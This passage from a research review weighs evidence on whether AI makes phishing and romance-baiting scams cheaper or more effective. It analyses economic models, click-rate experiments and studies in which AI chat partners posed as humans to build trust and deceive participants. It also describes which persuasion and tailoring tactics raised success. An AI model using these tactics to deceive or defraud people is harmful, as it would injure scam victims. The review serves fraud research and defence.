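Herley also co-wrote the best-developed argument against this view. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) argues that phishing, like fishing, suffers from the tragedy of the commons. Anyone can fish in the open sea, and every boat takes fish that another could have caught. Each crew does what is sensible for itself, and together they exhaust the stock and stay poor.

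In phishing, the stock is money. Let X be the pool of "phishable" dollars, which belong to people who would fall for a phishing email and whose banks would let the money go. New users and new savings refill the pool at a rate f(X). Phishers take H dollars from it each year. A theft can also make the victim more careful with whatever is left, so the pool shrinks by m × H, where m is at least 1. The pool holds steady when the two flows match, which means that the amount phishers can go on taking every year is

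H = f(X) / m.

When phishers together put in very little effort, they steal very little. More effort raises the yearly total at first, but it also shrinks the pool they steal from. The total peaks and then falls, because enormous effort empties the pool and leaves little to steal.

No phisher can stop others from targeting the same pool of victims. If an hour of phishing pays better than an hour of other work, newcomers join until it no longer does. At that point the average phisher earns no more than in another job, and the total amount stolen equals the total cost of stealing it.

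If new software makes phishing cheaper, the first people to use it do well. Then others copy them, total effort grows, and the return falls until it matches the new, lower cost. If phishers had already passed the peak in takings, the extra work reduces the total stolen. Herley said in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return.

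Suppose an hour of phishing brings in $100, minus $1 for every thousand hours that phishers work in total.

| Cost of an hour of phishing | Total hours worked | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | 30,000 | $2.1 million |
| $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million |
| $20 | 80,000 | $1.6 million |

In the commons model, when the cost of phishing falls from $50 to $20, phishers work 30,000 more hours but steal $900,000 less in total. When it falls from $70 to $50, they steal $400,000 more. The model therefore predicts that cheaper phishing reduces losses only if phishers already work more hours than the number at which total theft is highest.

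Herley and Florêncio argued that phishers must be past the peak, because before it more effort still brings in more money and so attracts more people. They allowed that phishers might stay below the peak if something kept newcomers out, or if working at peak effort would cost more than it brought in. But they treated a business with costs that high as impossible, which seems too strong. Costs are that high in the $70 row, and those phishers still make a living on a smaller scale. A scam that needs weeks of paid conversation may well be in the same position.

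Their argument is more convincing for ordinary phishing. A survey had found that 66% of the population had already received phishing emails, so there was no large group left to contact. They estimated American losses at about $61 million a year, around a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey estimate. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million web users typed a password into a phishing site, that half of these users had their accounts compromised, and that each of those victims lost $200. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market, and dividing the $61 million among them gives around $540 each.

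The $200 is the weakest part of the estimate. It is the median loss in a survey whose average was $886, and a total should be based on the average. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the average because one or two wild claims can double it. Using it would raise the estimate to about $270 million, which is still much less than the survey figure.

They also explained why people keep phishing if it pays so badly. Stories of easy money attract newcomers, and disappointed phishers may earn more by selling them tools. They answered the objection that phishing was too new for profits to have settled by arguing that gold rushes end quickly. More than 100,000 people set out for the Klondike within six months of the news of gold there, and two years later most of the gold was gone.

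On this view, a growing volume of phishing emails is a sign that phishers are doing badly, but it is still bad for everyone else. Herley and Florêncio thought the loss of trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the stolen money, and cheaper phishing worsens that loss of trust even if phishers steal less.

### How to tell which model is right

The two models make different assumptions about who is left to rob, but several of their predictions are the same.

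| | Lower costs open up new victims | Phishing is a commons |
|---|---|---|
| The pool of victims | Includes many people whom scammers have ignored because pursuing them cost too much | Is limited, and many criminals already exploit it |
| Competition | A single scammer has the population to themselves | Each theft leaves less for other criminals |
| Attempts when costs fall | Rise | Rise |
| Average success rate when costs fall | Falls | Falls |
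| Total stolen when costs fall | Rises | Falls, if criminals are past the peak |

Both models are therefore consistent with a surge in AI-written scam messages and a falling success rate. They differ on the total amount stolen and who loses it. If lower costs make it profitable to target new victims, more of the losses should fall on people whom scammers used to leave alone, such as those with modest savings, those who are hard to persuade and speakers of less common languages. If phishing is a commons, more criminals should be competing for much the same victims and each should be earning less.

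National loss totals are a weak test because many other things affect them. Comparing countries by language might be a better one. LLMs have made it much cheaper to write fluently in languages that few scammers speak, but have changed less for scammers who already wrote good English. If losses grew faster where those languages are spoken than in English-speaking countries with similar scams and banking rules, that would be good evidence that cheaper fraud reaches new victims.

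Growth in fraud also depends on how wary people become. In Herley's 2012 example, cutting the cost by 90% raised the number of victims per million from 3,400 to 8,200. If the extra scams then taught half of the viable people to be careful, the number would fall back to about 3,500, because the remaining viable people would be fewer and harder to pick out. So a moderate rise in caution can cancel a very large fall in cost, though the exact numbers depend on how good the scammer's clues are.

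Each model may be right about a different kind of scam. Password phishing has been cheap for decades and has reached nearly everyone, as the commons model requires. Romance-baiting takes so much labour that scammers have had to leave many people alone, so it probably has room to grow. AI might first increase the losses from romance-baiting and later reduce them, once enough people have learned to distrust friendly strangers, though nobody knows how long that would take.

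### What an hour of AI phishing earns

Heiding and colleagues estimate the profit from cheaper phishing in dollars. Their economic model multiplies the click rate, which was the same for AI and expert emails, by the conversion rate (the share of clicks that lead to a payment) and by the payoff from each success. It then subtracts costs and the wage the phisher could have earned elsewhere.

With a conversion rate of 2.35% and a payoff of $136, an email of either kind brings in about $1.72. The model assumes that each AI email takes one minute of human time and each expert email takes 30, so the AI phisher sends 60 an hour and brings in about $103, while the expert sends two and brings in about $3.50. After a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour and a few cents per email for AI and web domains, the AI phisher makes $95 an hour and the expert loses $2, entirely because AI saves time.

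The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), uses a global average wage instead of the Russian one. With that wage, AI earns $98 an hour and the human expert makes a profit of $1.20. A difference of about $3 in the assumed wage therefore determines whether human experts lose money.

Other assumptions matter more. The table recalculates the 2024 figures, changing one assumption at a time.

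| Assumption changed | AI, profit per hour | Human expert, profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | $95 | −$2 |
| Each success brings in $1,100 | $827 | $23 |
| Each success takes one more hour of work | $52 | −$2 |
| Each success takes ten more hours of work | $6 | −$3 |
| The expert's 30 minutes cover all 25 recipients | $95 | $81 |

The $136 payoff comes from an industry estimate. The phishing losses reported by the FBI for 2025 average about $1,100 per complaint, although people with small losses may not report them and criminals don't keep everything that victims lose. Experts who phish by hand break even at a payoff of about $216. Above that, phishing was already profitable without AI, so AI increases the profit rather than making phishing profitable for the first time.

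Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for fraud, so they took the 2.35% from marketing, where it is the median share of visitors who become customers. They also tried 0.6% and 7.9%, the lowest and highest averages for any industry. At Russian wages, and ignoring the cost of building the tool, AI phishing is profitable if more than about 0.2% of clicks lead to a payment. Phishing by human experts needs about 3.7%. If the true rate lies between these two, AI makes phishing profitable where it would otherwise lose money, so cheaper phishing would lead to more fraud. The range of marketing figures makes this plausible, but those figures describe shoppers rather than fraud victims.

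The model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their profits too high. The omission inflates the profits from AI most. A phisher using AI to send 60 emails an hour has a success about every 80 minutes, so ten hours of further work on each success would wipe out nearly all the profit. An expert who sends two emails an hour has a success only about once every 40 hours, so the extra work would make little difference. Schneier, a co-author of the study, and Raghavan had previously argued that this later work is the real limit on scams. If AI can do the persuading, much of the $95 may remain, though criminals would still have to cash out.

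The most surprising problem is that the model counts 30 minutes of writing for each person the experts emailed, although they wrote only one message, about interdisciplinary research jobs, and all 25 people in their group received it unchanged. Divided among the group, the writing took just over a minute per person. At that rate the experts would have earned about $81 an hour, and most of the AI's advantage disappears.

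Heiding and colleagues note that one message suited this group because its members were all connected with universities, and that it would probably do badly with a larger and more varied audience. That is a fair point, and AI tailoring should help most with such an audience. But the comparison combines the click rate of a shared email with the cost of individually written ones. The experiment didn't test whether an expert who spent half an hour on each person would get more clicks than the AI. The model likewise assigns 15 minutes per recipient to the ordinary scam email, treating it as what Herley calls a non-scalable attack, although a scammer can send the same text to any number of people.

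These assumptions also affect the study's best-known claim, that AI raises the profits of phishing by up to 50 times. The figure appears to come from the only case in the 2024 version where human experts make money, which assumes Russian wages and the highest conversion rate. There the AI earns $339 an hour and the experts $6, a ratio of about 55. The same case in the journal version gives $342 and $9, a ratio of 36, although the abstract still gives 50. These ratios are not very informative, because they become enormous whenever the human profit is close to zero. In the 2024 case, the AI's profit per email is $5.64 and the experts' is $3.05, a ratio of less than 2.

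A profit of $95 an hour would not last long if anyone could earn it, because in the commons model it would attract newcomers until it shrank to an ordinary wage. Heiding and colleagues add that such large profits may last only until people and companies adapt. But by the study's timings, an AI phisher can continue until the average email brings in only about 14 cents, while a human expert has to stop below $2.75. AI could therefore keep it profitable to phish people who are too cautious, or have too little money, to be worth an expert's time.

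## Do AI-written phishing emails fool more people?

AI-written phishing emails get clearly more clicks than ordinary ones when the AI tailors them to each recipient. A single AI-written email sent to everybody does about as well as one written by a competent person.

### Tailoring roughly doubles the click rate

The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, which is also the source of the $0.03 cost estimate. Stefan Czybik and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular security training.

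They searched the web for information about each employee and found some for 4,010. For most of these people, AI models wrote a short profile and then an individual email, usually about a conference, a seminar or a possible collaboration. A senior researcher who knew phishing well wrote to another 100, picked at random, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Nearly everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice written by a person or an AI-written invitation to a survey about communication at the university.

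| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give the AI's rate for tailored emails as 10.0%, which they calculate from the number of emails sent. The other rates are based on the number delivered, so the comparable figure is 10.4%.

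They also report that tailoring multiplied clicks by 2.74, but their average click rates of 10.0% for AI-tailored emails and 3.9% for generic ones give a ratio of about 2.6. The higher ratio includes the researcher's 24 clicks, which raise the rate for all tailored emails to 10.8%. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the team work, reports that AI tailoring multiplied clicks by 2.4, which is 10.0% divided by the 4.1% rate for the human-written generic email.

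A bigger problem is that these ratios compare different groups of people. Every tailored email went to someone with a public profile, while 85% of the generic emails went to staff without one, who clicked less often. Some generic emails did go to a random sample of staff with public profiles. Of the 547 who received them, 32 clicked, or 5.9%. The click rate for the AI-written emails, 10.4%, is only 1.8 times as high. Allowing for chance, the true ratio is probably between about 1.25 and 2.5.

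Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tailoring, because the emails had different subjects. A conference invitation may interest academics more than a password reset does, and nobody tested the same invitation on everyone. Other parts of the design probably lowered the click rates. The staff knew a phishing exercise was coming, and the university's privacy rules led the team to use small AI models that could run on its own computers.

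These small models did worst with the people about whom they knew most. The researchers divided the staff with public profiles into three equal groups by the length of the profile the AI had written:

| Length of the AI's profile | Clicks on AI-tailored emails | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

Tailoring added almost nothing for the third of staff with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI stuck closely to the facts when it had only a few, but paraphrased them and drifted off the subject when it had many, which made the emails vaguer. Prominent people may also be wary of unsolicited conference invitations, since they presumably get a lot of them. They don't seem to be warier in general, because they clicked on generic emails about as often as their colleagues did.

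The human researcher's 24.2% click rate is less certain than the AI's because it rests on 99 emails by one author. The true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's. However, the researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click, while the AI's emails cost about 30 cents per click.

Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's result as an upper bound on what better AI models could achieve. That seems wrong, because a person could do better with more than seven minutes per target, and a better model might make better use of the same web pages.

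### A tie among 101 volunteers

In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI and human experts each got 54% of recipients to click. It used a much stronger model than the Braunschweig experiment did, but it had only about 25 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that better AI closes the gap with people.

The published percentages come from small groups. The ordinary scam email got clicks from 3 of 26 people, the experts' emails from 13 of 24, the AI's from 14 of 26, and the AI's with human help from 14 of 25. One more click in any group would have raised its rate by about four points. With so few people, the AI's emails could be as much as 28 points better or worse than the experts'. Heiding and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a large effect. This sample was enough to show that the AI beat the ordinary email, but far too small to show that it equalled the experts.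 The AI's click rate was about 4.7 times the ordinary email's, but any ratio from 1.5 to 14 would fit the data.

The ordinary email is also a weak baseline. Heiding and colleagues started with spam from their own inboxes, but many email programs blocked it, so the researchers made the text less suspicious until every program they tested let it through. The final email was junk mail that mentioned a research seminar. Beating it shows that the AI writes better than some spammers, but a capable criminal wouldn't have sent that email.

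The success of the experts' single shared email suggests that one good message can work as well as individually tailored ones when the audience is fairly uniform. This is some evidence against the importance of tailoring, but the groups were too small for it to outweigh the Braunschweig results. In later comments, about 40% of those who had received AI emails said the personal content made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

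The volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers what they studied or worked on, so they had good reason to expect relevant messages from strangers. The staff in Braunschweig had reason to expect phishing. This difference in expectations probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 10%, so only comparisons within each experiment are meaningful.

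A year earlier, AI had done clearly worse than people. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent Starbucks-themed emails to 112 people recruited at and around a university. Some of the emails followed the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message look credible and relevant and behave as the recipient expects. The 2023 results came as ranges:

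| Type of email | Click rate, 2023 | Click rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

AI caught up with the experts between the 2023 and 2024 experiments partly because the experts' rate fell by at least 15 points, which better AI can't explain. The task also changed. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote one gift-card offer for everybody from a single-sentence request, whereas the 2024 system researched each person and worked from long, carefully tested instructions. The two experiments therefore can't show how much of the AI's improvement came from a better model and how much came from tailoring and better instructions.

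### Fluent writing adds little by itself

If tailoring accounts for most of the gain, an AI that writes the same email for everyone should have little advantage over a person. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 9,129 employees of a large public university, including student workers. Lateral phishing emails are sent from inside an organisation, typically from an account that a criminal has taken over.

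GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote emails to the same three briefs. In one, a supervisor asks an employee to fill in a form about professional development; in another, the university invites staff to reserve glasses for a solar eclipse; and in the third, an unfamiliar colleague offers remote work. The researchers lightly edited the professional's drafts to match the AI's in sender, subject, urgency and level of personal detail, so that the emails differed mostly in wording. Anyone who clicked reached a page that asked for information such as a password.

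| Subject of the email | Clicked, human author | Clicked, AI author | Share of clickers who entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 50% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 39% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 23% |
| All | 10.9% | 12.2% | 44% |

The AI's overall lead is 1.2 percentage points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen. Nearly all of the lead comes from the eclipse email, where the AI did significantly better. But each author wrote only one email on each subject, so the result may reflect those two emails more than a general difference between AI and people.

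The subject and apparent sender mattered far more than the author. Across both authors, the supervisor's request drew 21.5% of recipients and the job offer 4.7%. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing exercises, describes a similar spread in an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates. A threat to their course registration got 37.3% of them to click, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions.

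*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested untailored AI phishing outside universities, in real organisations of different sizes. Czybik and colleagues put the number of participants at 36,699. Click rates passed 30%, particularly in smaller companies, but AI-written emails beat traditional phishing only in some cases.

This evidence shows that AI adds little to the work of someone who already writes well, but not how much it helps a scammer who writes badly. The 2023 Starbucks experiment comes closest to testing that because it used a real phishing email as its baseline. 30–44% of people clicked on GPT-4's untailored version, compared with 19–28% for the real email. With 28 people per group, this is weak evidence, but it fits the common-sense idea that AI helps bad writers most.

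### Personal details help only if they fit

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which personal details make an email more believable. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write each worker eight phishing emails with increasing amounts of detail. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would click, investigate, delete or report it. The study produced 1,436 usable ratings.

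| Details available to the AI | Convincingness (0–100) | Would click |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most detailed emails clearly increased the number of people who said they would click. Adding a name and job title, the easiest details to find, may have helped a little, but the difference could be due to chance. Mentioning a coworker and a project seems to have helped more, but outsiders often can't find those details. The workers had given them to the researchers, so a criminal relying on web searches would probably have fewer useful details and more wrong ones.

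Wrong details made people suspicious. One worker doubted an email because it mentioned lesson plans and "I don't do lesson plans". Another received an email supposedly from an events team, but their workplace had no such team. About a third of all comments on personal content described it as a reason for doubt, usually because it was wrong or vague. People also distrusted accurate emails that were sent in an unusual way, such as with a link to a document that a colleague would normally have shared on Microsoft Teams. An AI can learn someone's job title from a website much more easily than it can find out how that person's office works.

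Of the workers who said they wouldn't click, 37% would have reported the email when it mentioned only their workplace. With the most detail, only 28% would have reported it, and more would have just deleted it. If people behave this way in real offices, a tailored attack could go on longer before the security team hears about it.

Ratings of AI emails based on social media profiles show a similar pattern. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from the files of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Among the 35 AI emails, the more personalised ones tended to seem less suspicious (correlation −0.49). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails and in only two of the ten least suspicious.

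These are survey judgements, and people who say they would click may not do so at work. But they help explain the Braunschweig results. Francia and colleagues instructed their AI to include every detail it had been given, while the Braunschweig models made the details vaguer when they had a lot of them. An email's success seems to depend on how many correct and relevant facts it contains, which is determined by both the quality of the AI and how much information is public.

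### Clicks are not losses

A victim loses nothing just by clicking a link. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, only 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data, ranging from 50% for the supervisor's request to 23% for the job offer. The share was 44% whether the AI or the professional wrote the email. So the click rate seems to be a reasonable measure for comparing emails that differ only in wording, but a poor one when their subjects differ.

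The main result from Braunschweig doesn't show whether AI tailoring leads to more stolen passwords, because people who clicked saw a training page at once and had no chance to enter a password. Someone who clicks on a password-reset notice expects to type a password, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation expects to read about a conference. In a follow-up survey that very few people answered, recipients of AI-tailored emails gave curiosity as their strongest motive for clicking. Curious people may well close the page when it asks for a password. If so, tailoring would multiply the number of stolen passwords by less than 1.8, and stealing money takes further steps.

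Unlike criminals, the researchers also had help getting past email filters. In Braunschweig, the university put the team's server on its list of approved senders, and Bethany and colleagues' emails bypassed the filters entirely. Bethany and colleagues report that their university's systems caught 18,693 phishing attempts over 60 days, while another 934 got through and caused incidents. On those figures, filters stopped about 95% of attacks. Filters may do worse against tailored emails, since the one in Braunschweig flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the team exposed to it.

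Most of these experiments tested university students and staff. Universities publish a lot about their staff, and academics often hear from strangers about conferences and joint projects. AI tailoring may work less well on a plumber or a pensioner, who has no staff page and doesn't expect such invitations.

These experiments also used AI models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4, Heiding and colleagues used mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than their own models had. Today's AI would probably get more clicks than these experiments found, though the experiments can't show how many more.

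### Cheaper or more effective?

Whether AI makes phishing cheaper or more effective depends on which emails the AI-written ones replace. The table applies the Braunschweig click rates for staff with public profiles to the 3,177 people who received AI-tailored emails.

| Email sent to the same 3,177 people | Expected clicks | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | about 190 | One email |
| Tailored by AI | 330 | About $95 |
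| Tailored by a person | about 770 | About 370 hours of expert work |

An attacker who switches from the generic email to AI gets about 140 more clicks. AI makes the phishing more effective in this case, since each recipient is more likely to click. Switching from the human expert to AI saves nine full working weeks but loses more than half of the clicks, so the phishing becomes cheaper and less effective.

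For most people, the realistic baseline for judging AI-written phishing is the generic email. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security firm Barracuda that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails. Bethany and colleagues describe an earlier study of 113 million emails, which found that even criminals who had taken over a work account, and could have read their victim's correspondence, mostly sent generic text.

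AI has not been shown to write better phishing emails than a capable person. But it can still raise the click rate, and not merely make phishing cheaper, because hardly anyone was getting phishing emails that a capable person had tailored to them.

However, the gain from AI tailoring is smaller than the 4.5-fold improvement often used to illustrate it. If tailoring multiplies the return by 1.8, an AI email that costs three cents pays for itself only when the ordinary version earns nearly four cents on average. With a 4.5-fold improvement, the ordinary version would need to earn only nearly one cent. AI also can't tailor emails to everyone. Almost half of the Braunschweig staff had no public information for the AI to use, although criminals can get personal details in other ways, such as from stolen databases.

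None of these experiments compared a leading model of late 2026 with a person who researched each target. If such a model matched the Braunschweig researcher's 24% click rate at roughly the price of the AI emails in that experiment, staff with public profiles would be about four times as likely to click on its emails as on generic ones, and a human expert with seven minutes to spend would no longer have an advantage.

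## Can AI win trust in long conversations better than human scammers?

AI can probably win a stranger's trust by text at least as well as an ordinary person with a little training. Nobody has compared it with an experienced scammer, or tested whether people who trust it would send it their savings.

The question matters most for the most costly scams, such as romance-baiting, where most of the work is talking to victims. An AI that chats as well as a person would make these scams cheaper to run, and one that chats better would also make them succeed more often.

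### Nearly nine in ten workers only talk

Gressel and colleagues interviewed their 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, smuggler, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so people who had got out are probably overrepresented.

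The insiders' accounts fit three stages, which the researchers call hook, line and sinker. Workers first contact and screen people. They then talk with each remaining target daily for weeks or months, and gradually start to give financial advice. In the last stage, senior staff introduce the fake trading platform and press for larger and larger deposits.

Of the 145 insiders, 127 described a systematic handover before the victim paid. One worker said a manager took over the account once the victim agreed to invest. Another, whose job was to make victims believe they could have a family together, never learned how the company took their money.

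In the Myanmar division, roughly 260 people, or 87% of the staff, worked only on the first two stages, finding and befriending targets. The other 40 included managers, launderers and technicians, so only a few can have specialised in extraction. Personnel staff there confirmed the numbers, but other divisions may be organised differently.

Gressel and colleagues expect scam operations to automate the chatting first and keep people for the last stage, extracting the money. That stage is short and requires improvisation, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. An AI would therefore only have to win people's trust and pass them on to a human who could talk them out of their savings.

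Even so, winning that trust can take a lot of patience. One victim told the researchers about refusing to invest for a long time and telling the scammer it was too risky. The scammer praised the victim's caution and apologised for causing any discomfort. Later he suggested that the victim help manage his own account and began to describe the future they would share, and the victim gradually gave in.

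### A week of texting with two strangers

To test whether AI could do this work, Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers from one university's community and networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten later dropped out, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would text two people. One of the two was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

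The participants texted each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. Both partners followed a plan based on scam manuals, moving from small talk to more personal subjects, but the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The participants then rated their trust in each partner from 1 to 5. The AI averaged 3.78 and the humans 3.31, according to Greenberg's (2026) WIRED article, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as whether the participant could confide in the partner. Its lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, could be due to chance.

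Participants also sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages. One called it "a very good listener" and another found its company "almost addictive". When the AI asked them to install an app, 46% complied, compared with 18% when the human partners asked.

### The human side of the comparison was weak

The human partners were recruited from the lead author's university, had only six hours of training and some feedback after the pilot, and chatted as part of their regular jobs. Greenberg's article calls the human partner an expert in romance scams, but the paper doesn't support that.

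Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their recruits lacked a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of someone in forced labour, so they regard the human results as a conservative estimate of what a scam operation can achieve. Workers in the compounds, though, handle dozens of conversations at once. They may be more skilled than the recruits but give each target less attention, and attention seems to be what participants liked about the AI.

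The humans and the AI also made different requests. The humans recommended a puzzle game. The AI asked participants to try a productivity app and review it. It claimed to have helped a friend improve the app, a project it had first mentioned two days earlier. Many people would do more to help a new friend with a project than to try a game. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests might have made participants suspicious. But they could have swapped the apps for half of the participants, which would have shown how much of the gap was due to the app.

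The paper doesn't report which request came first, or how the researchers checked that people had installed the app. Greenberg writes that 46% "agreed to download" it, so the figure may include people who agreed but never did.

The two percentages also represent few people, about ten who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it, and the result of a test would depend on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise about 18% of the time. The evidence that participants trusted the AI more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were more willing to do what it asked.

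The experiment lasted only a week, much shorter than most romance-baiting scams, and nobody in it asked for money. Gressel and colleagues reply that the trust-building stage often only has to produce enough trust for a handover. They say the 46% measures "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss". They also argue that university volunteers probably know more about technology than typical victims, so more vulnerable people might be easier to deceive.

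That last argument is only partly convincing, because the volunteers also had a good reason to trust both partners, whom they had met through a university study. A stranger who texts unexpectedly has no such introduction. The volunteers also had to keep chatting every day, whereas many real targets stop replying after a message or two. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI is better at getting a conversation started.

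When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one, although only one participant had worked it out without being told. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which also makes scams look obvious to their victims afterwards. But the AI may also have been recognisable all along to anyone who considered the possibility. If so, its advantage could shrink as more people suspect that a friendly stranger is an AI.

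### Invented confidences create closeness

People may warm to an AI partly because it shares a lot about itself. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested this on 492 students at German universities. Each student spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to questions with a partner of the same gender. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by one of six real students or by an AI playing one of six invented students.

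When the questions were personal and the students believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to real students (average scores of 4.48 and 3.85). In small talk, the real students scored higher than the AI (4.33 and 3.82), but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's personal answers contained more words about itself, its feelings and other people, and students felt closer to partners who used more of these words.

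The AI's answers were prewritten, so it couldn't respond to anything the students wrote, and they were about as long as the human ones. Its lead therefore can't have come from paying close attention or writing more. Sharing invented secrets seems to have been enough. Romance-baiting manuals already tell workers to do this, so the AI was good at an old technique. But with only six sets of answers on each side, the result may partly reflect how open those six students happened to be.

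Telling students that their partner was an AI lowered the average score from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. These students also wrote shorter replies. A scammer using AI therefore has a lot to lose if the target suspects they are talking to an AI.

### AI against paid and professional persuaders

Other researchers have compared AI with much stronger human opponents, but at influencing opinions, quiz answers and small donations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) concluded from earlier studies that LLMs can match human persuaders. An LLM's persuasiveness seems to depend on the model, the type of conversation and the subject.

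Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its view were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without that information they were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but the *Author Correction* (Salvi and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The experiment shows that GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had personal information, but not that the information was the reason.

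Scams depend on deception, and Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. Human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. People chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35.4% of the time when a human did. DeepSeek v3 had a smaller lead over humans at deception and no clear lead overall.

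Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. Counting right and wrong answers together, it began about 13 points ahead and lost roughly a point with each question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. After people confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, the rate at which they followed its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The rate for human persuaders barely fell after the same thing happened.

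This could be a problem for an AI that has to keep up a lie for weeks. However, quiz takers could often tell from their own knowledge that the AI was wrong, whereas a scam victim sees profits on a fake trading platform that seem to prove the scammer right. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants even forgave the AI for forgetting their names.

The strongest human opponents appear in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three experiments, people discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The researchers measured how much each conversation changed people's agreement with the policy, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

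| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they achieved (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

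An AI that poses as a romantic partner faces much the same limits, because a person can't type 300 words in a second. It would probably lose most of this advantage unless the scam moved to a setting where long messages look natural, such as a group that shares investment tips. But the slowed AI still matched coached debaters, who changed opinions about twice as much as random online workers did. Scam compounds often use trafficked people as chat workers, and few of them are likely to be as persuasive as a champion debater.

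In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had people decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### From pennies to savings

This is the best evidence that AI can outdo professionals at getting money from people, but the money was a small bonus that participants had just received, and it went to a well-known charity. People asked for their savings have far more reason to hesitate, check the story or ask a relative. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's persuasiveness may differ when more is at stake.

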